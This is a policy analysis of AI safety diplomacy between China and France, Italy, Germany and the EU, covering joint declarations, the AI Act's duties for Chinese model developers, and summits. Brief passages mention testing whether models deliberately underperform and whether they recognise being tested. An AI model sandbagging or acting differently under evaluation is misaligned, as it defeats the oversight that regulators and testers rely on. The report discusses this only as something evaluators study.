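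Zeng told Global Times that the two countries agreed at a fundamental level on ethics, safety, security and governance, and that this laid the foundation for practical cooperation. He expected them to share solutions to common risks, such as privacy breaches and the lack of an effective framework for ethical and secure AI. Both examples fit the declaration's emphasis on present-day harms.

The ten points cannot prove "fundamental" agreement, because *anquan* covers so much more in China. Zeng's claim is more convincing if it means only that French and Chinese thinking does not rule out joint work on technical safety.

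He also thought the declaration was in line with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched in October 2023, and presented the declaration as an example of China putting that initiative into practice. The French may not have seen it that way. The declaration's text welcomes the Bletchley Declaration and the work of two UN bodies by name, but does not mention the Chinese initiative.

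### December 2025: one mention in a preamble

Macron returned to China from 3 to 5 December 2025, and the two presidents issued a statement on global governance. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025) mentions AI once, in a preamble that lists the 2024 AI declaration and joint declarations from 2019 and 2023 as a basis for the new statement. The five numbered points cover the UN, trade and the G20, China's latest governance proposal, the world economy, and the two countries' hosting of the G7 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC in 2026.

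The presidents therefore repeated the AI declaration's title and its general support for the UN, and added nothing on AI. They left out risks, data, authors' rights, cyber threats, language and work. The earlier promises still stood, since the preamble reaffirms the whole declaration, but the presidents did nothing here to advance them.

In an addition that could matter indirectly for AI, France "attaches importance to and appreciates" China's Global Governance Initiative, a broad proposal about the international order that is separate from the 2023 AI initiative. Diplomats use "appreciates" when they do not want to write "supports", but the wording is still more favorable than anything the 2024 text says about a Chinese plan. Chinese officials can quote it when they argue that AI rules should come from the UN.

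The leaders also discussed AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with French President Emmanuel Macron* (2025). Xi listed it with biomedicine and new energy as a field for business. Macron named AI governance, along with climate and biodiversity, as an area where the two countries could cooperate more. MLex interpreted this as a sign of willingness to cooperate in *China, France eye closer cooperation on digital trade, new energy, AI* (2025). The ministry was evidently willing to report that a European leader had raised AI governance, so its silence six months later about Yvette Cooper's views on AI safety is slightly more telling, and may mean that she did not press them in Beijing.

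The remark led to no separate text on AI. Xinhua's *Macron's China visit strengthens ties, boosts cooperation on global issues* (2025) lists joint statements on global governance, climate and the environment, nuclear energy, agriculture and food, and the situations in Ukraine and Palestine. The joint statements of May 2024 had covered the Middle East, the environment, agriculture and AI, and only AI did not return in some form.

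By then TC260's framework addressed loss of control, so the two governments could have taken a sentence on it from China's own guidance. It is unclear why they did not. France had already held its summit, so it no longer needed Chinese attendance, and trade and Ukraine were probably more urgent for Macron.

### What came of the French declaration

China kept the most specific promise in the 2024 text by sending Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the summit France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Zhang told Macron that China was ready to carry out the two countries' "important consensus", China Daily (2025) reported. China also signed the summit statement, which listed that year's Shanghai conference among the next milestones.

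China invited France to the Shanghai conference of July 2024, which produced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). The declaration calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", but it does not show whether France took part.

The declaration did not create a working group, set a budget or schedule a second meeting. The Chinese readout of the December 2025 talks mentions no working group or joint AI safety project, and the cooperation documents signed that day covered nuclear energy, food, education, the environment and other subjects. French and Chinese experts may have started work based on the declaration, but neither president mentioned any.

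Climate policy is a useful comparison because China and France followed up their texts on it. They issued a statement on biodiversity and oceans on the same day as the AI declaration. Ten months later, in a climate statement published by the French Foreign Ministry, they cited the biodiversity and oceans statement and prepared common positions on the Paris Agreement. In the climate version of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), issued that December, they promised to carry out commitments going back to 2019.

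Each Franco-Chinese text on climate can prepare for the next negotiation, because climate diplomacy has a treaty and a yearly UN conference. AI diplomacy has no treaty, and its summits change hosts. Part of the difference between the two subjects therefore comes from these arrangements rather than from a lack of interest in Paris or Beijing. But countries can set up a working group without a treaty, as the declaration with Canada shows.

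France has also continued to make AI agreements with its allies, so signing an AI text with China was not a special favour to Beijing. In 2026 France and Japan issued a joint declaration on AI cooperation, published by the Japanese Foreign Ministry as *Déclaration conjointe franco-japonaise sur la coopération dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle*. In it, the two leaders discussed AI's effects on diplomacy, security, science and industry.

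### Italy: many joint bodies, little on AI

Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, visited Beijing less than three months after Xi's trip to France. Italy had left the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, in December 2023. Meloni agreed to a three-year action plan, which TOP Center's *Italy in Beijing* describes as a result of that departure.

The Italian Government's *President Meloni meets with Premier Li Qiang during official visit to China* (2024) reports that Meloni and Li discussed global challenges "from artificial intelligence to climate change" and agreed on the need for common solutions. At a business forum on the same trip, Meloni warned that AI could concentrate wealth further and that ignoring this would be a serious mistake, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Her warning was about an economic risk, which is far from the accidents and weapons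 that safety researchers worry about.

In its main chapters, the Italian Government's *Piano d'azione per il rafforzamento del Partenariato Strategico Globale Cina-Italia (2024-2027)* (2024) sets out cooperation on trade, finance, science, the environment and health without mentioning AI. The science chapter covers other subjects in some detail, including green aviation, Antarctic research, a satellite that monitors electromagnetic signals and a Chinese mission to an asteroid.

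Yet the plan includes many of the channels for cooperation that the French declaration lacks. It supports a joint science and technology commission, an annual science week at which ministers can meet, and a new dialogue between the two countries' intellectual property authorities. Officials could add AI safety to the science commission's agenda without creating a new body. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2025) announced that the countries' foreign ministers chaired an intergovernmental committee in October 2025. The committee had three working groups, including one on science, technology and higher education, but the ministry did not describe any of them as a group on AI.

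Italy has since continued to focus mainly on trade. Foreign Minister Antonio Tajani went to Beijing in April 2026 and signed an action plan to promote Italian products in China, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The strategic partnership between Italian and Chinese companies need to be revitalised* (2026).

### Germany: AI pacts with others

Friedrich Merz made his first visit to China as German chancellor in February 2026, with a 30-member business delegation. The joint press statement of 25 February was mostly about trade. According to the summary in GMT8 Press' *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Federal Republic* (2026), China noted German concerns about dependency and trade imbalances, and Germany acknowledged Chinese concerns about limits on high-tech exports. The two governments also agreed to continue talking about climate change. The summary does not mention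 AI, and MLex's *China, Germany vow deeper trade ties, dialogue on export controls* (2026) also focuses on trade.

According to the Chinese State Council, Premier Li Qiang raised AI with Merz as an "emerging" industry, like biopharmaceuticals, in which China and Germany could do more business. He also called for universities, institutes and companies to do more joint research and development. This appeal covered science in general, and German officials would have to separate harmless projects from those with military uses.

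In the same month, Germany made AI agreements with two other countries. On 14 February its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration of intent on AI with Canada in Munich. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents the declaration together with an alliance of "trusted partners". A few days later Wildberger launched an AI pact with India, as Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) announced in *Deutschland und Indien schließen Pakt für KI* (2026). The pact builds on a digital dialogue the two countries have held since 2017.

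The German government thus had the staff and the willingness for AI diplomacy, but was conducting it with countries other than China. That choice is easy to defend as a way to build an AI industry with trusted partners, but harder to defend on safety grounds, because a government most needs a contact in the country whose models it trusts least.

The main texts with France, Italy and Germany compare as follows:

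| Date | Partner and legal form | Words on AI safety | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | France: joint declaration by the presidents, politically binding only | Measures against "potential and actual risks"; safe, reliable and trustworthy systems | China attended the Paris summit in 2025; the text set up no working group |
| July 2024 | Italy: three-year action plan between governments | None in the chapters on trade, finance, science, environment and health | Intergovernmental committee with a science and technology group, 2025 |
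| December 2025 | France: joint statement on global governance | None; the preamble cites the 2024 declaration | None specific to AI |
| February 2026 | Germany: joint press statement | None in published summaries | Further dialogue on trade concerns and climate |

### A model for Europe, or a way to divide it

As soon as the French declaration appeared, Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called it a model for China's partnerships with other European countries. Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the paper that cooperation with France could drive cooperation with Europe as a whole in research, law and regulation.

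Two presidents can agree on a text in weeks, while the EU first needs a common position among 27 governments. A declaration on shared AI risks does not require either side to share technology or change its laws. If several European states signed similar declarations, Chinese regulators would hear the same requests from each of them and might come to treat those requests as normal.

Neither Italy nor Germany has so far followed France's example in the texts compared here, and France itself did not repeat it. Liu Baocheng, a Chinese expert at the University of International Business and Economics, said in 2024 that research institutions and businesses would have to take a greater part for the declaration to be truly implemented.

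The opposite worry is that China deals with European governments one at a time to weaken their unity. OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, argues this about Merz's trip. In Hangzhou, his hosts showed him humanoid robots that danced and boxed. OSW thinks such displays are meant to make German industry and technology more dependent on China's, and that the German government may in time become less willing to back a confrontational EU policy.

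China could get a tough EU measure blocked by persuading a few member governments, without winning over officials in Brussels. Member governments decide most trade and market laws by qualified majority, and four of them can block a proposal if they represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half. If China persuaded those three that the measure would lose them orders, they would need only one more government to block it. An AI declaration would be at most a small part of that persuasion.

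Some Chinese commentary adds to the suspicion. The same Global Times article presented the French declaration as a challenge to American dominance in AI, and Liu Baocheng used it to criticise a "hegemonic mind-set" in Washington. In February 2026 the foreign ministers of China, Germany and France held their first three-way meeting, in Munich. Wang Yi called it an innovative step, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China, Germany, and France Hold Trilateral Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). Governments in smaller EU states might well have worried that no one at the meeting represented them.

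But the AI texts are poor evidence of division. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval two weeks after Xi left France, and the declaration could not have exempted any Chinese model from it. Italy backed more dialogue between China and the EU in its action plan, including on digital matters. Germany told Xi that it also supported such dialogue, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. OSW's warning is a forecast about trade and industrial dependence, and it doesn't identify any vote that Germany has already changed.

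The danger therefore arises mainly when money is at stake, and is slight when talks cover only safety. A European government that wanted to copy France could keep it slight by telling the Commission and its neighbours beforehand what it planned to raise, and by sharing what it learned. It could also ask for something narrower than ten points, such as a named contact for incidents. The December 2025 statement could have provided for one in a single sentence but did not, and the British dialogue has not publicly produced one either.

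## The European Union's dialogue with China on AI rules

Alongside its members' own agreements, the European Union discusses digital rules with China through the High-level Digital Dialogue between the European Commission and a Chinese vice-premier. The dialogue has taken place twice, in September 2020 and September 2023. A ministerial meeting on digital issues planned for June 2026 did not take place, and weeks later the Commission gained the power to fine Chinese developers of general-purpose AI models.

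### The rounds of 2020 and 2023

Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission vice-president for digital policy, and Chinese Vice Premier Liu He held the first round of the dialogue by video link on 10 September 2020. They covered technical standards, AI, unsafe products sold online, digital taxes and research. The dialogue then lapsed until April 2023, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced on a visit to Beijing that it would resume.

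The second round took place in Beijing on 18 September 2023. Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, co-chaired it with Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier whom China later sent to the Paris AI summit. EEAS's *EU-China* (2023), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, lists AI on the agenda alongside online platforms, research, flows of industrial data and product safety.

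The meeting came at a good time to compare AI rules, because China's Interim Measures for generative AI had taken effect a month earlier and EU negotiators were still settling the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its delegation presented the draft Act and called for an ethical use of AI that respects human rights, while the Chinese side gave an update on its own digital policies. The Commission reported an exchange of views on AI but no joint conclusion. IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, reported that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, called the meeting a chance to introduce the EU's "comprehensive digital rulebook". His description suggests that the EU was there to explain its rules rather than negotiate them.

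The two sides achieved firmer results on subjects other than AI. The Commission and China's customs administration signed an action plan on unsafe products sold online, promising to exchange information rapidly, hold regular workshops and train companies. The Commission also complained that European firms in China could not make full use of their own industrial data. The EU later welcomed an agreement between Jourová and Zhang to ease cross-border flows of non-personal data, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. In August 2024 the Commission's trade department and the CAC, China's internet regulator, opened a regular channel on data flows. The CAC is also the most important Chinese regulator for AI, but the channel was set up to discuss data.

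The product safety plan is a better template for cooperation on AI than anything the two sides said about AI that day. It names an authority on each side and specifies what information they will exchange. Under an AI version, the Commission's AI Office and the CAC might warn each other when a model behaves dangerously. This would be harder to agree on because a model's ability to break into networks may be a state secret, unlike a fault in a phone charger.

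### Jourová on extreme risks and Xinjiang

Jourová had reasons beyond consumer protection for talking to China. The Italian news agency ANSA quotes her as saying that the "extreme risks posed by the exponential growth of AI" would require effective global governance. The EU was already working on its own AI Act and on AI principles with the G7, which does not include China. She thought these efforts were too narrow given China's position, and that dialogue was needed "despite our approaches being far apart".

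At the same meeting she asked for a clear commitment to universal human rights. She cited a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, the western region where the Chinese authorities have placed Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities under intensive surveillance.

These two requests are hard to combine in one conversation because the EU wants the Chinese state to help control extreme risks from AI while objecting to the control that state exercises in Xinjiang. A Chinese official could agree to the first request but would almost certainly reject the second. Leaving out Xinjiang might have made the meeting easier, but the Commission would then have discussed the dangers of AI while ignoring one that a UN report had already described.

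Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023) mentions neither human rights nor extreme risks, and reports that the two sides saw "broad common interests and strong complementarity". The Commission's press release mentions human rights but not extreme risks, so the evidence that extreme risks came up is Jourová's own statement. ANSA reports no Chinese reply to it. Jourová also said that both sides had agreed to contribute to the UN secretary-general's plan for an advisory body on AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration six weeks after her visit, but at Britain's invitation, and no public source links the two.

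### The meeting that fell through in June 2026

There is no public record of a third round. At the 2023 meeting, the two sides also promised to revive the ICT Dialogue, a technical channel on information and communication technology that began in 2009 and had not met since 2020. Officials may have restarted it quietly, but no result on AI safety is publicly known.

The EU and China had planned a digital meeting in Beijing on 23 June 2026. Twelve days beforehand, Bermingham (2026) reported in *Have trade tensions scuppered EU-China talks ahead of tough Brussels decisions?* that it would not take place and had no new date. It was probably the third High-level Digital Dialogue, although Bermingham did not call it that, because the Financial Times described it as a ministerial dialogue on digital issues. The Financial Times reported that China cancelled it at short notice, along with a meeting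 involving a senior EU diplomat. Reuters repeated this account in *China cancels high-level meetings with EU, FT reports* but could not verify it. A Chinese spokesman said only that the two sides were keeping in touch about the dialogues.

China gave no reason, according to *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24. The most likely reason is trade. Chinese exports to the EU had grown by 16.4 per cent in the first five months of the year, and EU leaders were about to discuss a tougher policy. The Commission's ideas included more frequent emergency tariffs and a new instrument to make companies rely less on Chinese suppliers, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China dialogue on digital issues postponed*. Both sides use cancellations to show displeasure. In 2025 the EU refused to hold an economic meeting with China because it saw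 too little progress on trade disputes.

These reports contain no sign that the two sides had quarrelled over AI. The digital meeting was easy to cancel because China lost no sales by staying away and the EU lost nothing that would have angered its industries.

The EU has meanwhile built up regular digital talks with other countries. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (Council of the EU, 2026), a progress note that the Commission prepared for ministers a week before the news of the cancellation, covers ministerial meetings with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada that discussed AI governance among other subjects. It also describes work with India, Brazil, Kenya and Morocco, but does not mention China.

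### Trade talks that went ahead

On 29 June, six days after the digital meeting should have taken place, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao opened a new forum in Brussels, the Trade and Investment Consultations. The European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Šefčovič and Minister Wang* (2026) lists four workstreams, none of them about AI safety: the balance of trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. The ministers are to meet once or twice a year, according to Xinhua's *China, EU to hold second meeting of trade, investment consultation mechanism* (2026).

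AI can still come up under export controls. Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat at Renmin University, said in The Straits Times' *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* that controls on AI, semiconductors and dual-use technologies would take several rounds to negotiate. In export-control talks, AI is a product that one side wants to buy and the other may refuse to sell, and discussing who may buy it does little to make it safer. Wang also expected Beijing to work more closely with Germany and France and to use differences within the EU, the tactic OSW warned about after Merz's visit.

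The ministers met again in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. Global Times' *China, EU reach consensus on areas including hybrid vehicles, rare earths* describes the outcome as a 16-point consensus. They agreed on an approach to trade in hybrid cars and on easier licences for Chinese rare earths. Their next full meeting is due in March 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026) reports that they also undertook to give advance warning when adding companies to export-control lists. The reported points do not include AI incidents, but the two sides have now accepted the principle of notifying each other about export controls, where both want to avoid surprises.

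Finance officials then met on 23 November and discussed economic policy and cooperation in the G20, according to Xinhua's *China, EU hold 17th economic, financial dialogue in Beijing* (2026). This was the third economic meeting in the five months after the digital meeting did not take place, so bad relations alone cannot explain why the two sides did not reschedule it. China's trade surplus with the EU reached €360.6 billion in 2025, and companies on both sides were pressing for relief, while people who worry about dangerous AI models have no comparable lobby.

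### A round table in Hangzhou

AI has been on the agenda at a lower level. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, meets regularly with the China Economic and Social Council. They held their 21st round table in Hangzhou on 14 September 2026. Xinhua reported 37 participants and listed the themes as "human-centred" AI, poverty and trade.

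Participants there came closer to discussing frontier risk than the trade ministers did. Luka Bogdan, from the European committee's civil society group, said that if AI got out of control, the consequences would be unforeseeable and very hard to manage, according to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), a report on the Chinese state website China.org.cn. Miao Wei, a former Chinese industry minister, called for more research on AI safety risks and for joint police work against cross-border crime involving AI. Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese business representative, said that no country could handle the risks alone or keep them out by closing its borders.

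Much of the rest concerned work and welfare. Lu Yi, a data specialist at Tsinghua University, wanted better social protection for people who lose their jobs to AI. Denis Jeambrun, a French trade unionist, suggested cooperation on basic research, robotics and chip production, though export controls would restrict work on chips.

Neither council can make rules or commit a government, but the European committee gives formal opinions on EU legislation, so its members could pass on what they heard. Their Chinese counterparts answer to Wang Dongfeng, a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body. This channel probably won't produce a technical exchange, but it has kept going while the ministerial one has not.

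### How the AI Act reaches Chinese developers

The Commission can apply the AI Act to a Chinese AI company without Beijing's agreement. The Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. A company that publishes a model for download as part of its business can fall under the Act even if Europeans get the model free. China's Interim Measures may not cover such a company.

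The duties have applied since August 2025. They depend on whether the model is open source, with public weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and whether it carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is similarly capable.

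| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
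| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its main model of late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each. Engineers usually count six operations per active parameter per token:

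6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. Under EU rules, an open-source developer in this position must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it doesn't have to run safety tests unless the Commission designates the model. Later Chinese models may well exceed the threshold, but Chinese laboratories have a reputation for efficient training, which helps a developer stay below it.

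Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can download and test an open-weight model without asking anybody, as Britain's institute does. If the results are alarming, it can order the developer to withdraw the model, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already saved. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. These powers matter more against a group like Alibaba, which has European customers to lose.

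A developer can also try to stay outside the EU's rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes over the developer's duties. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea in the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. This reduces Tencent's legal risk but does little for safety, because Europeans can still download the files, and a small European firm that built a product with them would be responsible for the model without having seen how it was trained.

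### What contact there has been with Chinese companies

There are few public signs of contact between the AI Office and Chinese developers. The Commission's first list of companies that had signed the Code of Practice, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. The code is voluntary, but signatories get a clearer path to compliance and a regular working relationship with the office.

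National regulators have gone further, using older laws. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Italy's competition authority had more success. It opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information, and closed it after the company promised better warnings. A European regulator thus got a Chinese AI developer to change its product without a treaty or diplomatic help, though the case was small and concerned consumer information rather than dangerous capabilities.

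The AI Act could produce similar exchanges about more serious risks. A Chinese company whose model carries systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact, and report serious incidents to the office. In principle, the office could learn of a dangerous malfunction from the developer before any Chinese ministry mentioned it.

Chinese law may restrict what companies can give the AI Office. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and it is uncertain whether the AI Office counts as one. A cautious company would ask the Chinese government before handing over training records or test results, and the Commission would then need a contact in Beijing.

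### Abram's case for cooperation

On 15 July 2026, three weeks after the failed meeting, ISDP, a research institute in Stockholm, published its interview with Tom Abram, the French researcher who favours more dialogue with China. He wants AI governance to become a regular field of cooperation, as climate change has been. He thinks Europeans should now be asking "where and how" to cooperate rather than whether to. Two months later, *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, put the question in almost the same way. Abram is more guarded than the article, as he wants targeted cooperation and warns against naivety.

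His first premise is that the EU and China are both leading AI regulators and that Beijing has shown interest in European approaches, including the AI Act. This is true, but Chinese officials can study the Act without meeting anyone from the Commission, and in June their government reportedly cancelled an opportunity to meet. Besides interest, cooperation requires the political willingness to meet, which rises and falls with trade relations between the EU and China.

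Abram also argues that misuse of AI crosses borders, citing disinformation and cyberattacks. The argument holds better for cyberattacks than for disinformation. Both governments object to criminals who break into hospitals or banks, although they may accuse each other of sheltering them. But they use the word disinformation differently. A Chinese regulator can apply it to a true report that embarrasses the Communist Party, so a European official who helped to detect disinformation in general could end up helping a censor.

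Abram's most practical proposal is on labelling. China has required visible labels and hidden marks in the metadata of AI-generated content since September 2025, and he thinks Europe can learn from it. The AI Act also requires developers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Engineers in both places need marks that survive when somebody crops, compresses or reposts an image, so a Chinese platform's experience from a year of using them would be useful to Europe.

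However, European labels are mainly meant to tell viewers what they are looking at, while the Chinese rules also help the authorities trace rumours. The Chinese rules require the metadata to identify the service that produced the content and to give it a reference number. A provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must keep records for at least six months. The EU could share research on durable marks and tests of how easily people remove them, but exclude any common system for identifying users. That limit answers the objection to Abram's proposal.

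His suggestion about registries is weaker. The CAC keeps four registries of algorithms and models, aimed especially at systems that could "shape public opinion" or "mobilize society". The AI Act also has a public database, but it covers systems that pose high risks in areas such as hiring or education. European officials could learn how the CAC tracks a fast-changing market with limited staff, but they could not adopt its test for which systems to register, because in a democracy the ability to mobilise society is not in itself a reason for a company to report to the state.

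For Abram, the deepest difference is between "rule of law" and "rule by law". He argues that the EU protects citizens' rights, primarily against abuses by the state, while China gives the state legal power to protect the social and political order from everyone else. The rules' stated aims partly support this view. The AI Act's aims include protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, while China's Interim Measures put national security and the public interest ahead of citizens' rights.

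But although the contrast fits the Act's bans on social scoring and its limits on police use of facial recognition, it fits the chapter on general-purpose models badly, because that chapter restrains companies and leaves national security uses alone. When the AI Office asks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it is using law to protect society from private actors, which is what Abram says China does. In this narrow area, the two regulators' jobs are more similar than he allows, which makes his case for cooperation on technical safety stronger than his summary of the obstacles suggests.

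EU and Chinese requirements also differ. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. TC260's latest framework describes several of the same dangers, but it is only guidance, whereas China's content rules are binding. A Chinese company preparing a model for both markets would therefore test its political answers to meet China's rules and check for dangerous capabilities to meet the EU's. The AI Office and TC260 could usefully compare methods for testing dangerous capabilities, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. The AI Office would have to keep political content off the agenda, and a Chinese delegation could most easily reintroduce it under "harmful manipulation".

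## Summits, United Nations bodies and other forums where both sides sit

Chinese and European officials also meet in multilateral forums, without having to arrange a bilateral meeting. Thirteen days after the EU–China digital meeting should have taken place, both sides were in Geneva for a United Nations conference on AI.

Diplomats can use such forums to agree on wording that officials at home can cite. Specialists can also use them to share how they test a model for dangerous abilities, what they found, and whether others get the same results. Exchanges between specialists do more for safety, but China and European states rarely take part in them together.

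### Britain invites China to Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China over the objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss, who argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious strategy was impossible "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers" (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

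China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley Park summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

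In his speech, Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an American defence analyst, told Henshall that Wu's remark about rights was an allusion to American limits on chip exports. Open release still matters to Europeans, who mostly get Chinese models by downloading them.

On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, who agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release. France, Germany, Italy and the EU joined that agreement, but China, which had been part of the general declaration from the start, did not.

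Experts disagreed about how much the invitation could achieve. Robert Trager of Oxford University noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 without being on good terms. Drexel answered that American diplomats often complain that China lets its rivalry with the United States hinder work on shared problems such as climate change and space debris. Both men were talking about the United States, but Europe's experience since then gives each of them some support. China agreed on an AI text with France in 2024 despite trade disputes with the EU, but it reportedly cancelled the EU's digital meeting in 2026, most likely because of such disputes.

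### Seoul and Paris

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation between their AI safety institutes. China was not in this group. It took part in the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the closing statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed. Its signatories promised to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards.

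The Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, along with 15 other developers. It promised to publish its own thresholds and safety plans before the next summit. Neither Zhipu nor the French developer Mistral, which made the same promise, appears to have published a plan in time.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China, France and the EU signed the closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) counts over 60 signatories and quotes their aim of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation and warned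 against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

China and the EU signed the Paris statement and Britain refused, which put China formally closer to the EU than Britain was. Signing was a poor measure of how seriously a government took AI safety, since Britain had the most experienced testing institute in Europe. The statement was mainly about access to AI, jobs and energy use, and it did not address the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on. It did not require China or the European signatories to test models or report accidents.

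### New Delhi and the next host

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain and the United States returned as signatories to the closing declaration, which China, the EU and more than 80 other countries and organisations also endorsed. So many could agree easily because the text is voluntary and concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI.

The summit also produced a plan for a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and good practice. Chinese and European specialists could use it to exchange methods, if their institutes contribute the tests they use in their own work. A safety institute may publish a test for biased answers but will probably withhold one for weapons knowledge, since the questions could help an attacker.

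*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that Western countries have gradually given AI safety less weight in their international agendas, and that the Paris and New Delhi summits turned to development, innovation and investment. This is a fair description of the two summits, but the shift was not only Western, since India hosted one of them and China signed the closing texts of both.

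Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Because it is outside the EU, it could invite Chinese testers without getting 27 governments to agree. It can also draw on Geneva's UN agencies, where Chinese and European engineers already meet.

### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese and European scientists have worked together more on the *International AI Safety Report* than on anything else that began at the Bletchley summit. The governments there asked for a review of the evidence on the most advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, agreed to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

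The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on what the most capable models can do, what harm they could cause and how well safeguards work. It does not include new experiments or recommend policies. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. In the main UN climate reports, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary line by line. The writers of the AI report can therefore describe a risk more bluntly than a summit declaration would, but a government does not endorse the findings by nominating an adviser.

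China nominated Zeng Yi as an adviser for the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024. He also helped with the Franco-Chinese declaration that month. The senior advisers to the first full edition included Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the German machine learning specialist Bernhard Schölkopf. The EU and several European states, including France, Germany, Spain and Switzerland, also nominated advisers. Because Britain also provides the secretariat, Europeans have a larger part in the work than the Chinese.

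Specialists get more from reviewing evidence together than from a summit, because they have to agree on what the evidence supports. If a European reviewer believes that models can recognise when someone is testing them and a Chinese reviewer doubts it, they can argue about the design of particular experiments, which diplomats seldom do. However, the reviewers work from published papers and cannot compare their national institutes' unpublished results.

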